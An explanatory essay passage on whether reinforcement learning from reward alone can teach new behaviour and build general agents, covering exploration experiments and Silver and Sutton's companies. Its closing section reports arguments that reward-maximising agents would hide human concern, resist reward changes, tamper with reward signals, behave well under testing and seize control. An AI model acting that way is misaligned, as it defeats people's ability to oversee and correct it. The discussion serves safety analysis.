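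The paper concludes that rewards can teach behaviour a model initially has almost no chance of producing, if they are detailed and accurate enough. In the successful cases, that chance started at 0.5% and 3.9%, which is low but far from zero. When the researchers first suppressed the correct answer to the maths problem, detailed rewards taught the model many of the intermediate steps, but it still never gave the right answer. Rewarding the steps also required someone to already know the solution.

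### Counting successes before training

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, controlled the starting chance even more closely by writing all the pretraining data themselves. Their models learned from 9 million games in a simple puzzle world. In a typical game, a locked chest blocks the way out, and the player has a key and a hammer. Normally the key works 80% of the time and the hammer does nothing. In 5% of cases the lock has changed, so the hammer always works and the key never does.

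When the key fails, the player cannot tell for certain which case applies. After one failure, the probability that the lock has changed is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2), or 21%. After two failures it is 57%. A player with one try left should then switch to the hammer, which wins 57% of the time, while the key wins 0.43 × 0.8, or about 35%.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues varied how often the games in the pretraining data contained this switch, from once in 23 such decisions to once in 23,000. They then trained the models with GRPO on 102,400 attempts. When the switch appeared once in 23 decisions, 21 of 30 runs learned it, but when it appeared once in 232 or less often, none of 90 runs did. Training made the switch rarer in these 90 runs because it kept rewarding the key, which usually works.

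The models faced nine obstacles, each with its own usual tool, and had to learn to switch to another tool when the usual one failed. They learned to switch on all nine obstacles in 53 of 210 runs, on none in 138, and on some but not all in only 19. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one obstacle during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned from its successes on other obstacles a general rule to try the other tool when the usual one fails.

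To predict which runs would succeed, the researchers estimated from the base model how many groups of attempts would contain at least one winning switch. If a single attempt at problem i has chance q_i of switching and winning, and each group has N attempts, the expected number is

Σ_i [1 − (1 − q_i)^N],

with one term for each group. About 35 expected successful groups gave a run an even chance of learning the switch. With 10, the chance was about one in ten, and with 80 it was about nine in ten.

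The formula explains why large groups did worse. Suppose a model finds the winning switch in 2% of its attempts when the lock has changed. In groups of four, 102,400 attempts cover 25,600 problems, of which about 1,280 have a changed lock. Each of those groups has a 7.8% chance of including at least one winning attempt, so about 99 groups should succeed. In groups of 256, the same number of attempts covers only 400 problems. About 20 of them have a changed lock, so at most about 20 groups can succeed. In the experiment, the model learned the switch in nine of ten runs with groups of four, compared with one of ten with groups of 256.

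No run had learned the switch that appeared in one of 232 decisions. The researchers then tried it again with four or eight times the original budget, and 15 of 20 runs learned it, almost exactly the 15.1 predicted from the count. Based on the count, a run would need about 40 times the original budget to have an even chance of learning a switch ten times rarer.

In this world, the apparent limit on what reinforcement learning can teach was therefore a shortage of attempts. When successes are rare, the expected number of successful groups is close to the number of attempts multiplied by the chance of success. If the threshold for large language models were also 35 expected successful groups, learning a behaviour with a one-in-a-million chance would take about 35 million attempts, nearly seven times as many as DeepSeek-R1-Zero made. That is expensive but possible. A behaviour with a chance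 of one in 10^94, such as producing the single correct 20-token answer by choosing tokens at random, would still be infeasible to learn.

The number 35 is specific to this puzzle world. Changes to the training recipe raised the threshold up to about threefold, the models had at most 85 million parameters, and the researchers tested only variants of GRPO. But the results suggest caution about single experiments, because near the threshold one run can succeed completely while another with the same settings fails completely. The small model that reached only 10% on the film quotation might have learned it with more attempts.

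### Bonuses for unusual answers

A larger budget is one way to get more successes. Another is to make the model try more varied answers, using exploration bonuses like those for small environments. Visit counts are useless for text, so Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, use the model's own internal description of its answers. They average the hidden states the model produces while reading an answer, which gives a list of numbers h. The bonus is

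hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, where Σ = λI + Σ_j h_j h_jᵀ.

The sum runs over the answers the new one is compared with, and λ is a small constant that keeps Σ invertible. Suppose h has two numbers, λ is 1, and the model has already given nine answers with h = (1, 0). Another answer with h = (1, 0) gets a bonus of 0.1, while one with h = (0, 1) gets a bonus of 1.

Tuyls and colleagues added this bonus to the reward in GRPO, calculating it by comparing each answer with the rest of its group. On AIME 2024, the model did as well with 80 attempts as an ordinary GRPO model with 256. Across three maths benchmarks, it needed 3.2 to 13.4 times fewer attempts to match GRPO's pass@256. It also avoided the usual drop below the base model's pass@k at large k, and its answers were less typical of the base model than GRPO's.

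The same bonus can help without any training. The model writes a large pool of answers, and the algorithm picks a varied selection to check. In a test with protein sequences, where the check was a computer prediction of whether the protein would fold well, random selection needed 240 checks on average to find a plausible one. The bonus reduced this to 6.7. The model still has to write the whole pool, so the bonus reduces checking but not sampling. Foster and colleagues' theorem suggests a similar limit for training. The weakest models gained nothing or got worse, probably because their internal descriptions were less informative.

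Song and colleagues instead count how often a model has given each final answer, and an answer given N times earns a bonus of 1/√N. Counting is practical because the base model gave fewer than 50 different final answers per maths question on average, even with many samples. The bonus helped the models solve more training questions but did not reliably improve their test results. One likely reason is that it keeps rewarding wrong answers, even though a single check is enough to show that an answer is wrong.

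Subtracting a constant from the bonus worked better. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns extra reward if it has appeared fewer than four times and loses reward if it has appeared more than four times. In tests with two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, this version beat ordinary GRPO on nearly all measures, as did another version that penalises repeated answers within a group. The method depends on short final answers that a program can compare, so it would not transfer easily to essays or long proofs.

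### Proofs that nobody had written

By late 2026, language models had produced new proofs in mathematics and computer science that could not have been in their pretraining data. A model pretrained on human text can therefore go beyond what people have already worked out, at least when developers train it further and let it work on a problem at length.

This doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues' claim, which is about what a base model could produce with enough attempts, not what its training text contains. The base model might already have had a small chance of finding each proof.

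We also can't tell from such proofs how much reward contributed, because pretraining supplies much of the mathematical knowledge, and extensive search when the model is used can matter too.

To isolate the effect of reward, researchers would have to give the base model the same problem, tools and computation as the trained one. Even that comparison could be hard to interpret. Suppose a proof needs 100 correct steps, and training raises the chance of getting each one right from 80% to 98%. The chance of a complete proof rises from about one in 5 billion to 13%. The base model would fail in any realistic number of attempts, even though training only made the model more reliable at steps it could already take.

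## Could a general agent still be built from reward alone?

Language models that find new proofs still start from human text. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, think relying on such text will hold AI back because it contains only what people already know. In 2026, each founded a company to build agents that learn from their own experience.

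### The reward-is-enough hypothesis

*Reward Is Enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) proposes that all the abilities we associate with intelligence serve the single goal of maximising reward. A squirrel rewarded only for avoiding hunger has to recognise nuts, climb trees, remember where it buried its store and mislead watching rivals. These skills do not need separate rewards, because in a rich enough environment each of them leads to more food.

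This is a claim about what intelligence is for. AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), which introduces an interview with Sutton, describes it as the idea that maximising reward may be enough to *understand* intelligence. It could be true even if no agent could find intelligent behaviour by trial and error. But the four researchers also conjecture that a powerful reinforcement learning agent in a complex environment will develop these abilities in practice. They give no guarantee about how much experience it would need, and they accept that somebody could construct environments in which learning fails. The lock and the tree are such environments, so they don't refute the conjecture, and the dispute is over whether the real world resembles them.

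Much of the published criticism treats the reward-is-enough hypothesis as an explanation of intelligence, rather than as a conjecture about training. In *Building artificial intelligence* (TechTalks, 2021), Herbert Roitblat called the hypothesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and objected that the paper offers no specific evidence for it. Almost any behaviour is consistent with maximising some reward if one may choose the reward afterwards, so the charge of vagueness is fair against the explanation. The conjecture about training is testable, however, because somebody can build the agent and see what it learns.

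Other critics doubt that a single number can express everything an agent should care about. *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2022) and a longer journal reply, *Scalar reward is not enough*, argue for rewards with several components. Suppose a delivery robot can drive in three ways, which score 10 for speed and 0 for safety, 0 for speed and 10 for safety, and 4 for both. A weighted average of the two scores never favours the compromise, because the compromise always averages 4 and one of the extremes always averages at least 5. Rewarding the lower of the two scores does favour the compromise, so one number can work here, but only if the designer combines the scores in the right way.

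*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) argues that the field should re-examine three assumptions. One is that reward can capture every goal. Another is that learning means finding the solution to a task, when it could mean adapting indefinitely.

Silver and Sutton addressed that second point themselves in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). Their agent would have one long stream of experience instead of a chatbot's many short conversations. It would act on the world and be rewarded for measurable consequences, such as a user's resting heart rate or exam results. The Decoder describes world models as central to this vision.

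Part of their case for such rewards is that human judges miss some good decisions. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, recalls move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. Expert commentators thought it was a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win the game. If people had scored AlphaGo's moves one at a time, training would have made that move less likely, whereas a reward for winning made it more likely.

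However, the paper's main recent example, AlphaProof, did not learn from reward alone. AlphaProof, which writes proofs that a computer can check, started with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by trial and error. *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science* (Harris, 2025) reports that it reached silver-medal standard on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. This shows how far experience can extend human data, but not whether experience could have replaced that data.

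### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, launched publicly in April 2026 with $1.1 billion in funding, the largest seed round ever in Europe, at a valuation of $5.1 billion (Tech.eu, *Ineffable Intelligence launches with record-breaking $1.1B Seed round*, 2026). It wants to build a "superlearner" that it says will discover all knowledge from its own experience, beginning with basic motor skills (Google Cloud press release, 2026). The company expects the system to rediscover language, science and mathematics and then go beyond them.

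In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin write on behalf of Sequoia, one of the company's investors, that the company will not use pretraining or imitation. They point to Silver's record in Go. AlphaGo, which learned first from human games, was rated about 3,700 on the Elo scale of playing strength. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, reached more than 5,000 without learning from human games. With a gap of 1,300 points, the weaker player should expect to win about one game in 1,800.

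Huang and Lin also write that the agent will learn in "a world built to teach it". Whether the training is reward-only depends on how the company builds that world. Training would still be reward-only if a generator only varied the difficulty of tasks, as AdA's did. If the company put rewards along the route to language or physics, it would be giving the agent human guidance, like the guidance DreamerV3 got from the 12 milestones in Minecraft.

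So far Ineffable has announced funding, computing power and staff, but no results. As of June, it had no product (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund, has invested in the company and offers it access to the country's largest AI supercomputers. In September, Ineffable confirmed that it had hired six people as "cofounders" but declined to say more (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*). One of them, Junhyuk Oh, led the work on deriving learning algorithms from experience and will run reinforcement learning at the company. He and two of the others worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which was much weaker when trained without human data.

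### Oak Lab

Sutton founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. They start from what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains other agents. An agent therefore can't learn everything in advance and has to keep learning about whatever part of the world it finds itself in. According to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, the company's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses.

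*The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a talk by Sutton, outlines how such an agent would form abstractions. A kitchen robot can serve as an illustration:

1. The robot constructs a feature from what it senses, such as whether a drawer is open.
2. It sets itself the subtask of making that feature true.
3. It learns a way of acting that achieves the subtask from many starting points.
4. It learns a model of the result, for example that the drawer will be open in about three seconds.
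5. It plans with such models, choosing among whole skills instead of single movements.

The agent invents these subtasks itself, so the training still uses reward alone even if the agent rewards itself for opening drawers. But much of the design is unfinished. Sutton's own estimates of progress, as given in the blogger galtay's notes on the architecture, range from "seems done" to "lots of ideas, but no specific proposal". Other parts can't be completed until there is a method of continual deep learning, which would let a network learn from each new experience without losing what it already knows.

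Oak Lab's first research post addresses a part of that problem. A network that learns from a raw stream of experience adjusts its weights in response to noise as well as to real patterns. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* reports that the lab's new method, NetworkIDBD, learned the real pattern in tests where standard training absorbed the noise. It extends IDBD, an algorithm that Sutton published in 1992 for predictions that are weighted sums of inputs. Each weight w_i has its own step size α_i = e^(β_i), and both change with every example:

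w_i ← w_i + α_i · δ · x_i

β_i ← β_i + θ · δ · x_i · h_i

Here x_i is the input, δ is the prediction error, θ is a small constant and h_i is a fading record of recent changes to the weight. If the latest change is in the same direction as the recent ones, the product δ · x_i · h_i is positive and the step size grows. Changes caused by noise tend to cancel out, so the step sizes of weights with mostly noisy changes shrink. This could make learning from experience more efficient, but the result is about prediction and doesn't show that an agent can find rare rewards.

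Oak Lab's plan is also less strict about human data than Ineffable's. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Javed says that any amount of pretraining is fine as long as the model keeps learning afterwards. He also wants agents to learn from human culture as part of their experience. Sutton says that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends". They reject models whose weights never change once people start using them.

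The founders also reject the kind of training world that Ineffable's investors describe. Sutton calls any simulation "microscopic" compared with the real world. Javed asks how many engineers it takes to build one and keep correcting it when it is wrong. He wants agents to learn their own simulators from experience so that they can correct the errors themselves.

### Are useful tasks too long for trial and error?

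Put together, the results on exploration suggest an argument against training a general agent on reward alone:

1. Useful tasks have long effective horizons, so random play says almost nothing about which early decisions are good.
2. An agent can't cheaply find the structure that would shorten the search unless it has human data.
3. No available amount of computation can cover the search that remains.

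If all three premises are true, the plan fails. The long-horizon premise is true of some tasks, such as writing a program when the only reward comes from the finished program working. Silver and Sutton reply that the world is full of other signals. A company can track its sales every day, and a laboratory can measure the strength of every material it makes. If informative rewards arrive every ten steps or so, the length of the whole task matters little.

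But somebody has to decide which signals to use. If a company wants profit but rewards the agent for customer calls because calls often lead to sales, it has given the agent a hint about how to make a profit.

An agent's effective horizon can also shrink as it learns. A robot that moves its joints at random will almost certainly never make tea. But suppose it has already learned 20 skills for other reasons, including walking, grasping and pouring, and that making tea takes five of them in the right order. Choosing skills at random would then succeed about once in 20^5 (3.2 million) attempts. If each skill replaces ten decisions with three options each, a search without the skills would cover 3^50 (about 7 × 10^23) sequences. The premise is therefore weaker for an agent that has practised many other tasks than for one learning a single task from nothing.

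This moves the difficulty to the second premise, because the robot needs the *right* 20 skills. There are 59,049 sequences of ten three-way choices, and a robot that kept them all as skills would again face 3^50 combinations, so it needs some way to identify the few worth keeping.

### Who supplies the structure?

Self-play provides structure in games because the opponent always has a suitable level of skill. It works for chess because the two players have opposite goals and the rules determine who has won. Designing a bridge or finding a drug has no such opponent. People can turn parts of these tasks into contests, for instance by having a second agent look for the load that makes a bridge collapse, but they would have to define the contest and simulate the bridge.

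Curricula like those of XLand and AdA can help too, but they depend on generators that people wrote. If a generator's worlds have no electricity, none of its tasks can teach an agent about electricity. Human knowledge therefore still determines what the agent can learn, although this isn't human data in the strict sense, since nobody shows the agent what to do.

Every observation helps train a learned world model, so it needs neither an opponent nor a generator. MuZero learns a model and plans with it in board games and Atari. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that the field has no examples of this, but Javed narrowed the claim to models built on abstractions that the agent discovered itself. A learned model makes practice easier, but the agent still has to find out what the goal is, as the ARC-AGI-3 experiment with a perfect model showed.

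Language is the hardest test of this premise, and Ineffable lists it among the things to rediscover. Agents can invent simple signals from reward. Suppose one agent sees one of ten objects and sends one of ten symbols, and a second agent has to pick the object using only that symbol. They succeed by chance one time in ten, which is often enough to start learning. The vocabulary can then grow if new symbols become useful one at a time.

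The agents would develop their own language, though, not English. To learn English they would need contact with people who speak it, and rewards alone would not be enough. If a million people each scored ten of an agent's sentences every day, the agent would get 3.65 billion rewards a year, compared with about 10^94 possible sequences of 20 tokens. Children learn to speak because they hear speech all the time. *Reward Is Enough* treats imitation as one of the abilities that reward will produce, so an agent living among people could learn to copy them without being told to. It would then still be learning from human demonstrations, but through its own senses instead of from a training file.

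No theorem rules out an agent finding useful structure without human data. The lower bounds apply to environments that have no such structure, or whose structure is hidden from the agent. Trained agents have found rich structure in games, but not yet in anything as open as language or science.

### How far computation reaches

Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argues that methods that use growing computation beat methods built on human knowledge. He names search and learning as the two that scale best. But plain trial and error scales very badly. With three actions, each extra step without a reward triples the number of sequences to search, so a thousand times more computation extends an exhaustive search by about six steps. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the same increase doesn't extend the search by even one token.

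Experience in the physical world is scarcer still. A million robots each making ten decisions a second would make 3 × 10^14 decisions in a year, enough to try every sequence of 27 three-way choices once. In Harris's report on a panel discussion with Silver, the physicist Kyle Cranmer points out that reinforcement learning works well where experiments are fast and nearly free, while even harmless experiments on a real system take time and money. Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad, who works at the Large Hadron Collider, said that an agent learning to steer its proton beams could melt the beam pipe with a single mistake.

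The third premise is true if the search is close to exhaustive, but it doesn't apply to an agent that has found good structure. AlphaZero, for example, didn't need to search 10^47 chess positions. The argument therefore depends mainly on the second premise. More computation matters to Ineffable and Oak Lab to the extent that it helps an agent find structure, such as by training on more worlds or larger models of them.

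### At most one bit per episode

A different objection concerns how much a reward can teach. If an episode ends in success with probability p and in failure otherwise, the average information in the result is its *entropy*:

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

A reward that only marks success or failure provides at most one bit of information per episode on average, when the two outcomes are equally likely. If the agent succeeds once in 1,000 episodes, a success provides about 10 bits and a failure only 0.0014 bits, because less likely outcomes are more informative. The average is then 0.0114 bits per episode.

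| Chance of success | Bits per episode | Episodes per bit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.47 | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0114 | 88 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.000021 | 47,000 |

Text carries much more information than sparse reward. If a good language model needs an average of 2.5 bits to encode each token, a 1,000-token document contains 2,500 bits. That is about 220,000 times as much as the result of one episode when the agent succeeds once in 1,000 episodes on average.

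Yann LeCun made a similar comparison in a 2016 lecture, describing intelligence as a cake. Most of the cake was unsupervised learning, which predicts parts of the data from other parts. Supervised learning was the icing, and reinforcement learning was the cherry on top, because it provides only a few bits now and then. For language models, Toby Ord estimates in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that moving from prediction to reinforcement learning reduces the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. The factor is so large partly because a model may have to write many thousands of tokens before it gets one reward.

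In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman and his colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab used the limit to explain their finding that LoRA works as well as full training for reinforcement learning, even with very few added weights. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights while the original ones stay fixed. DeepSeek-R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers, so whether they were correct can have provided at most 5.3 million bits of information, or less than a megabyte. The smallest version of LoRA for a model with 8 billion parameters has about 3 million weights, which can hold that much information if each stores a few bits.

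That is a very small amount for such a large gain in ability. It fits the view that reinforcement learning on language models mostly selects among behaviors that pretraining has already made possible. An agent that starts from nothing would also need another source for what pretraining provides.

The calculation also reproduces the exponential bound for the lock. A code of 50 presses on three buttons contains 79 bits. If the agent presses at random and sees only whether the lock opened, each attempt provides about 81 × 3^−50 bits on average. Collecting 79 bits at that rate takes about 7 × 10^23 attempts, almost exactly the number random guessing needs.

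But if the agent sees when the lock jams, it needs only 51 attempts on average. The observations therefore supply about 1.6 bits per attempt, while the reward supplies almost nothing until the end. The main reply to the information argument is that observations can supply the information that reward lacks. A greyscale image of 84 by 84 pixels takes up to 56,000 bits to store, and an agent may see 20 of them a second. An agent that learns a world model by predicting these images gets its information the same way a language model does, and uses the reward only to decide what to do with it. LeCun's argument therefore counts against methods like REINFORCE that learn only from reward, but much less against the agents that Silver and Sutton describe.

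The number of bits is a crude measure. Much of the information in text concerns details such as which of two synonyms the writer chose, and much of the information in video is noise. A few bits about whether a plan worked can be more useful than either. The remaining gap is that an agent can learn how the world works from observations, but can learn what it is supposed to achieve only from the reward.

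### Evolution as a precedent

Evolution seems to show that reward alone can produce general agents. Natural selection worked without demonstrations or text. Its only signal was whether an organism left descendants, yet it produced animals that plan, and eventually people.

Evolution also had informative rewards at intermediate steps. A patch of skin that can tell light from dark helps an animal a little, and a slightly better eye helps it a little more. Each of these steps led to more descendants, much as a lock can reward every correct press. This precedent shows that at least one route to general intelligence has short gaps between rewards, but it doesn't show that an engineer's environment contains such a route, unless the engineer recreates the relevant parts of the natural environment.

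We also cannot tell how much luck it took for intelligence to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) point out in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* that only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to wonder about this, so we would find that it had evolved on our planet even if it had failed to evolve on nearly all others.

*Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates that all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history performed about 10^41 operations. Repeating that computation would take 100 trillion training runs of 10^27 operations each, which is around the scale of the largest recent runs. In defending his 20-watt goal, Sutton assumes that hardware performance doubles every 18 months. At that rate, hardware improvements alone would take about 70 years to close the gap. Simulating the animals' environment would require more computation, which the estimate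 leaves out. However, evolution wasn't directed at producing intelligence, and most of its computation didn't contribute to it, so a directed search could need far less, though nobody knows how much less.

The small size of what evolution found gives more hope. *A Critique of Pure Learning* (Zador, 2019) compares the human genome with the brain. The genome's roughly 3 billion letters hold about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The brain has about 10^11 neurons and 10^14 connections. Naming the target of one connection takes about 37 bits, so a complete wiring diagram would take about 3.7 × 10^15 bits, more than 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The genome must therefore contain compact rules for growing a brain that learns quickly and already has many useful tendencies.

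If those rules fit into less than a gigabyte, researchers might discover something equivalent. But a description can be short and still hard to find, like the lock's 79-bit code. Zador argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning during life, so he considers evolution, rather than childhood, the closest counterpart to training a neural network.

That distinction was central to an exchange in autumn 2025. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton called large language models a dead end because they don't learn continually from experience and have no real goals. He took animals as his model of how learning should work. Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, answered in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025) that animals don't start from nothing. A zebra runs soon after birth, too soon to have learned by trial and error. Researchers can't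 rerun evolution, so they pretrain on text, which Karpathy called "our crappy evolution". He thinks this produces a different kind of mind from an animal's, more like a ghost made of human writing. On a podcast that October, he also harshly criticised reinforcement learning, comparing it to sucking supervision through a straw.

Sutton discussed animals again in the interview with Sequoia Capital, arguing that no animal learns from labelled examples of how to move its muscles, and that school makes up a tiny part of what people learn. Javed added that somebody who copied the exact movements of Sutton's mouth would make a different sound, because their bodies differ. Both are good points about movement. Their interviewers replied that people build rockets using knowledge accumulated over thousands of years, which they acquire at school much faster than experience could teach it.

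The comparison with animals doesn't settle the matter in Sutton's favour. If evolution counts as part of the training, one can say that reward alone produced intelligence, but only with something like the amount of compute Cotra estimates. Counting only the animal's own lifetime brings the compute down a great deal, but the animal then starts with an enormous amount of built-in structure. At his talk in Heidelberg in 2025, Silver used a video of a baby playing with toys to illustrate how a machine might learn (Harris describes it), but an agent trained on reward alone would lack the structure the baby inherited from evolution.

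### Where the agent's goals would come from

A language model learns from human writing how people usually behave before any reward training. An agent trained only on reward lacks this starting point, so its goals all come from the reward and its experience of pursuing that reward.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton concede that agents acting on their own for long periods give people fewer chances to step in, and that agents which don't think in human terms may be harder to understand. But they also expect three safety benefits. First, an agent that keeps learning can adapt when its surroundings change or its hardware fails. Second, people can correct its reward over time, because user feedback would gradually adjust the neural network that turns signals from the environment into a reward. For example, if an agent told to make paperclips began to cause human concern,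 people could change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. Third, experiments in the real world take time, which would limit how fast such an agent could improve.

The brake would apply to an agent that learns from the physical world in real time, as Oak Lab intends, but hardly to one that gathers its experience in simulation on a very large cluster of processors.

In *"The Era of Experience" Has an Unsolved Technical Alignment Problem* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, objected to the plan for correcting rewards. He accepts that reinforcement learning could produce very capable agents, but he is concerned that nobody knows how to write a reward function that would make such an agent care about people. An agent that wants its current reward has a reason to hide signs that people are concerned, or to stop them from changing the reward. The signals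 it learns from are also easier to fake than to earn. For example, an agent rewarded for its user's reported happiness could do well by pressuring the user to report being happy.

Hard exploration gives some protection against reward tampering at first. Suppose an agent in an office building is rewarded according to the reading on an electricity meter. Tampering with the meter might take 30 precise steps, with no reward until the last. An agent that explores at random will almost never find those steps, but one that can plan with a good model of the building could work them out without trying them first. So the same progress that would make reward-only training work would also remove this protection. Byrnes is somewhat encouraged that people's inborn drives usually produce some compassion, but he thinks researchers don't yet understand those drives well enough to copy them.

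Critics of single-number rewards also worry that an agent maximising one number has no reason to stop once the result is good enough, and will give up anything the number leaves out. Vamplew and colleagues argue that rewards with several components would let designers keep safety separate from the task and set safety limits. This helps only if the designers know what to measure, and it leaves open how an agent would treat attempts to change those limits.

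On the panel in Heidelberg, Silver advised using reinforcement learning where mistakes are small, so that the agent can learn to avoid big ones. This works if small mistakes resemble big ones. An agent can learn to handle glass with care by dropping cups, but no series of small mistakes prepares it for the first time it can switch off its own supervision.

Michael Cohen, who co-wrote the theorem about agents that try everything, made the strongest proposal with Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024) argues that governments should not allow anyone to build sufficiently capable agents that use reinforcement learning to plan over long periods more effectively than people can, and should monitor the resources needed to make them. Such an agent would collect the most reward by taking control of whatever provides it and preventing anyone from interfering,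 so Cohen and colleagues expect a sufficiently capable one to try. A safety test that gives the agent a real opportunity to take control is dangerous, but without that opportunity a clever agent may notice and behave well until it has one. Their argument depends on the long-term objective, so it would also apply to a language model that had gone through enough reinforcement learning of this kind, even though the model started from human text.
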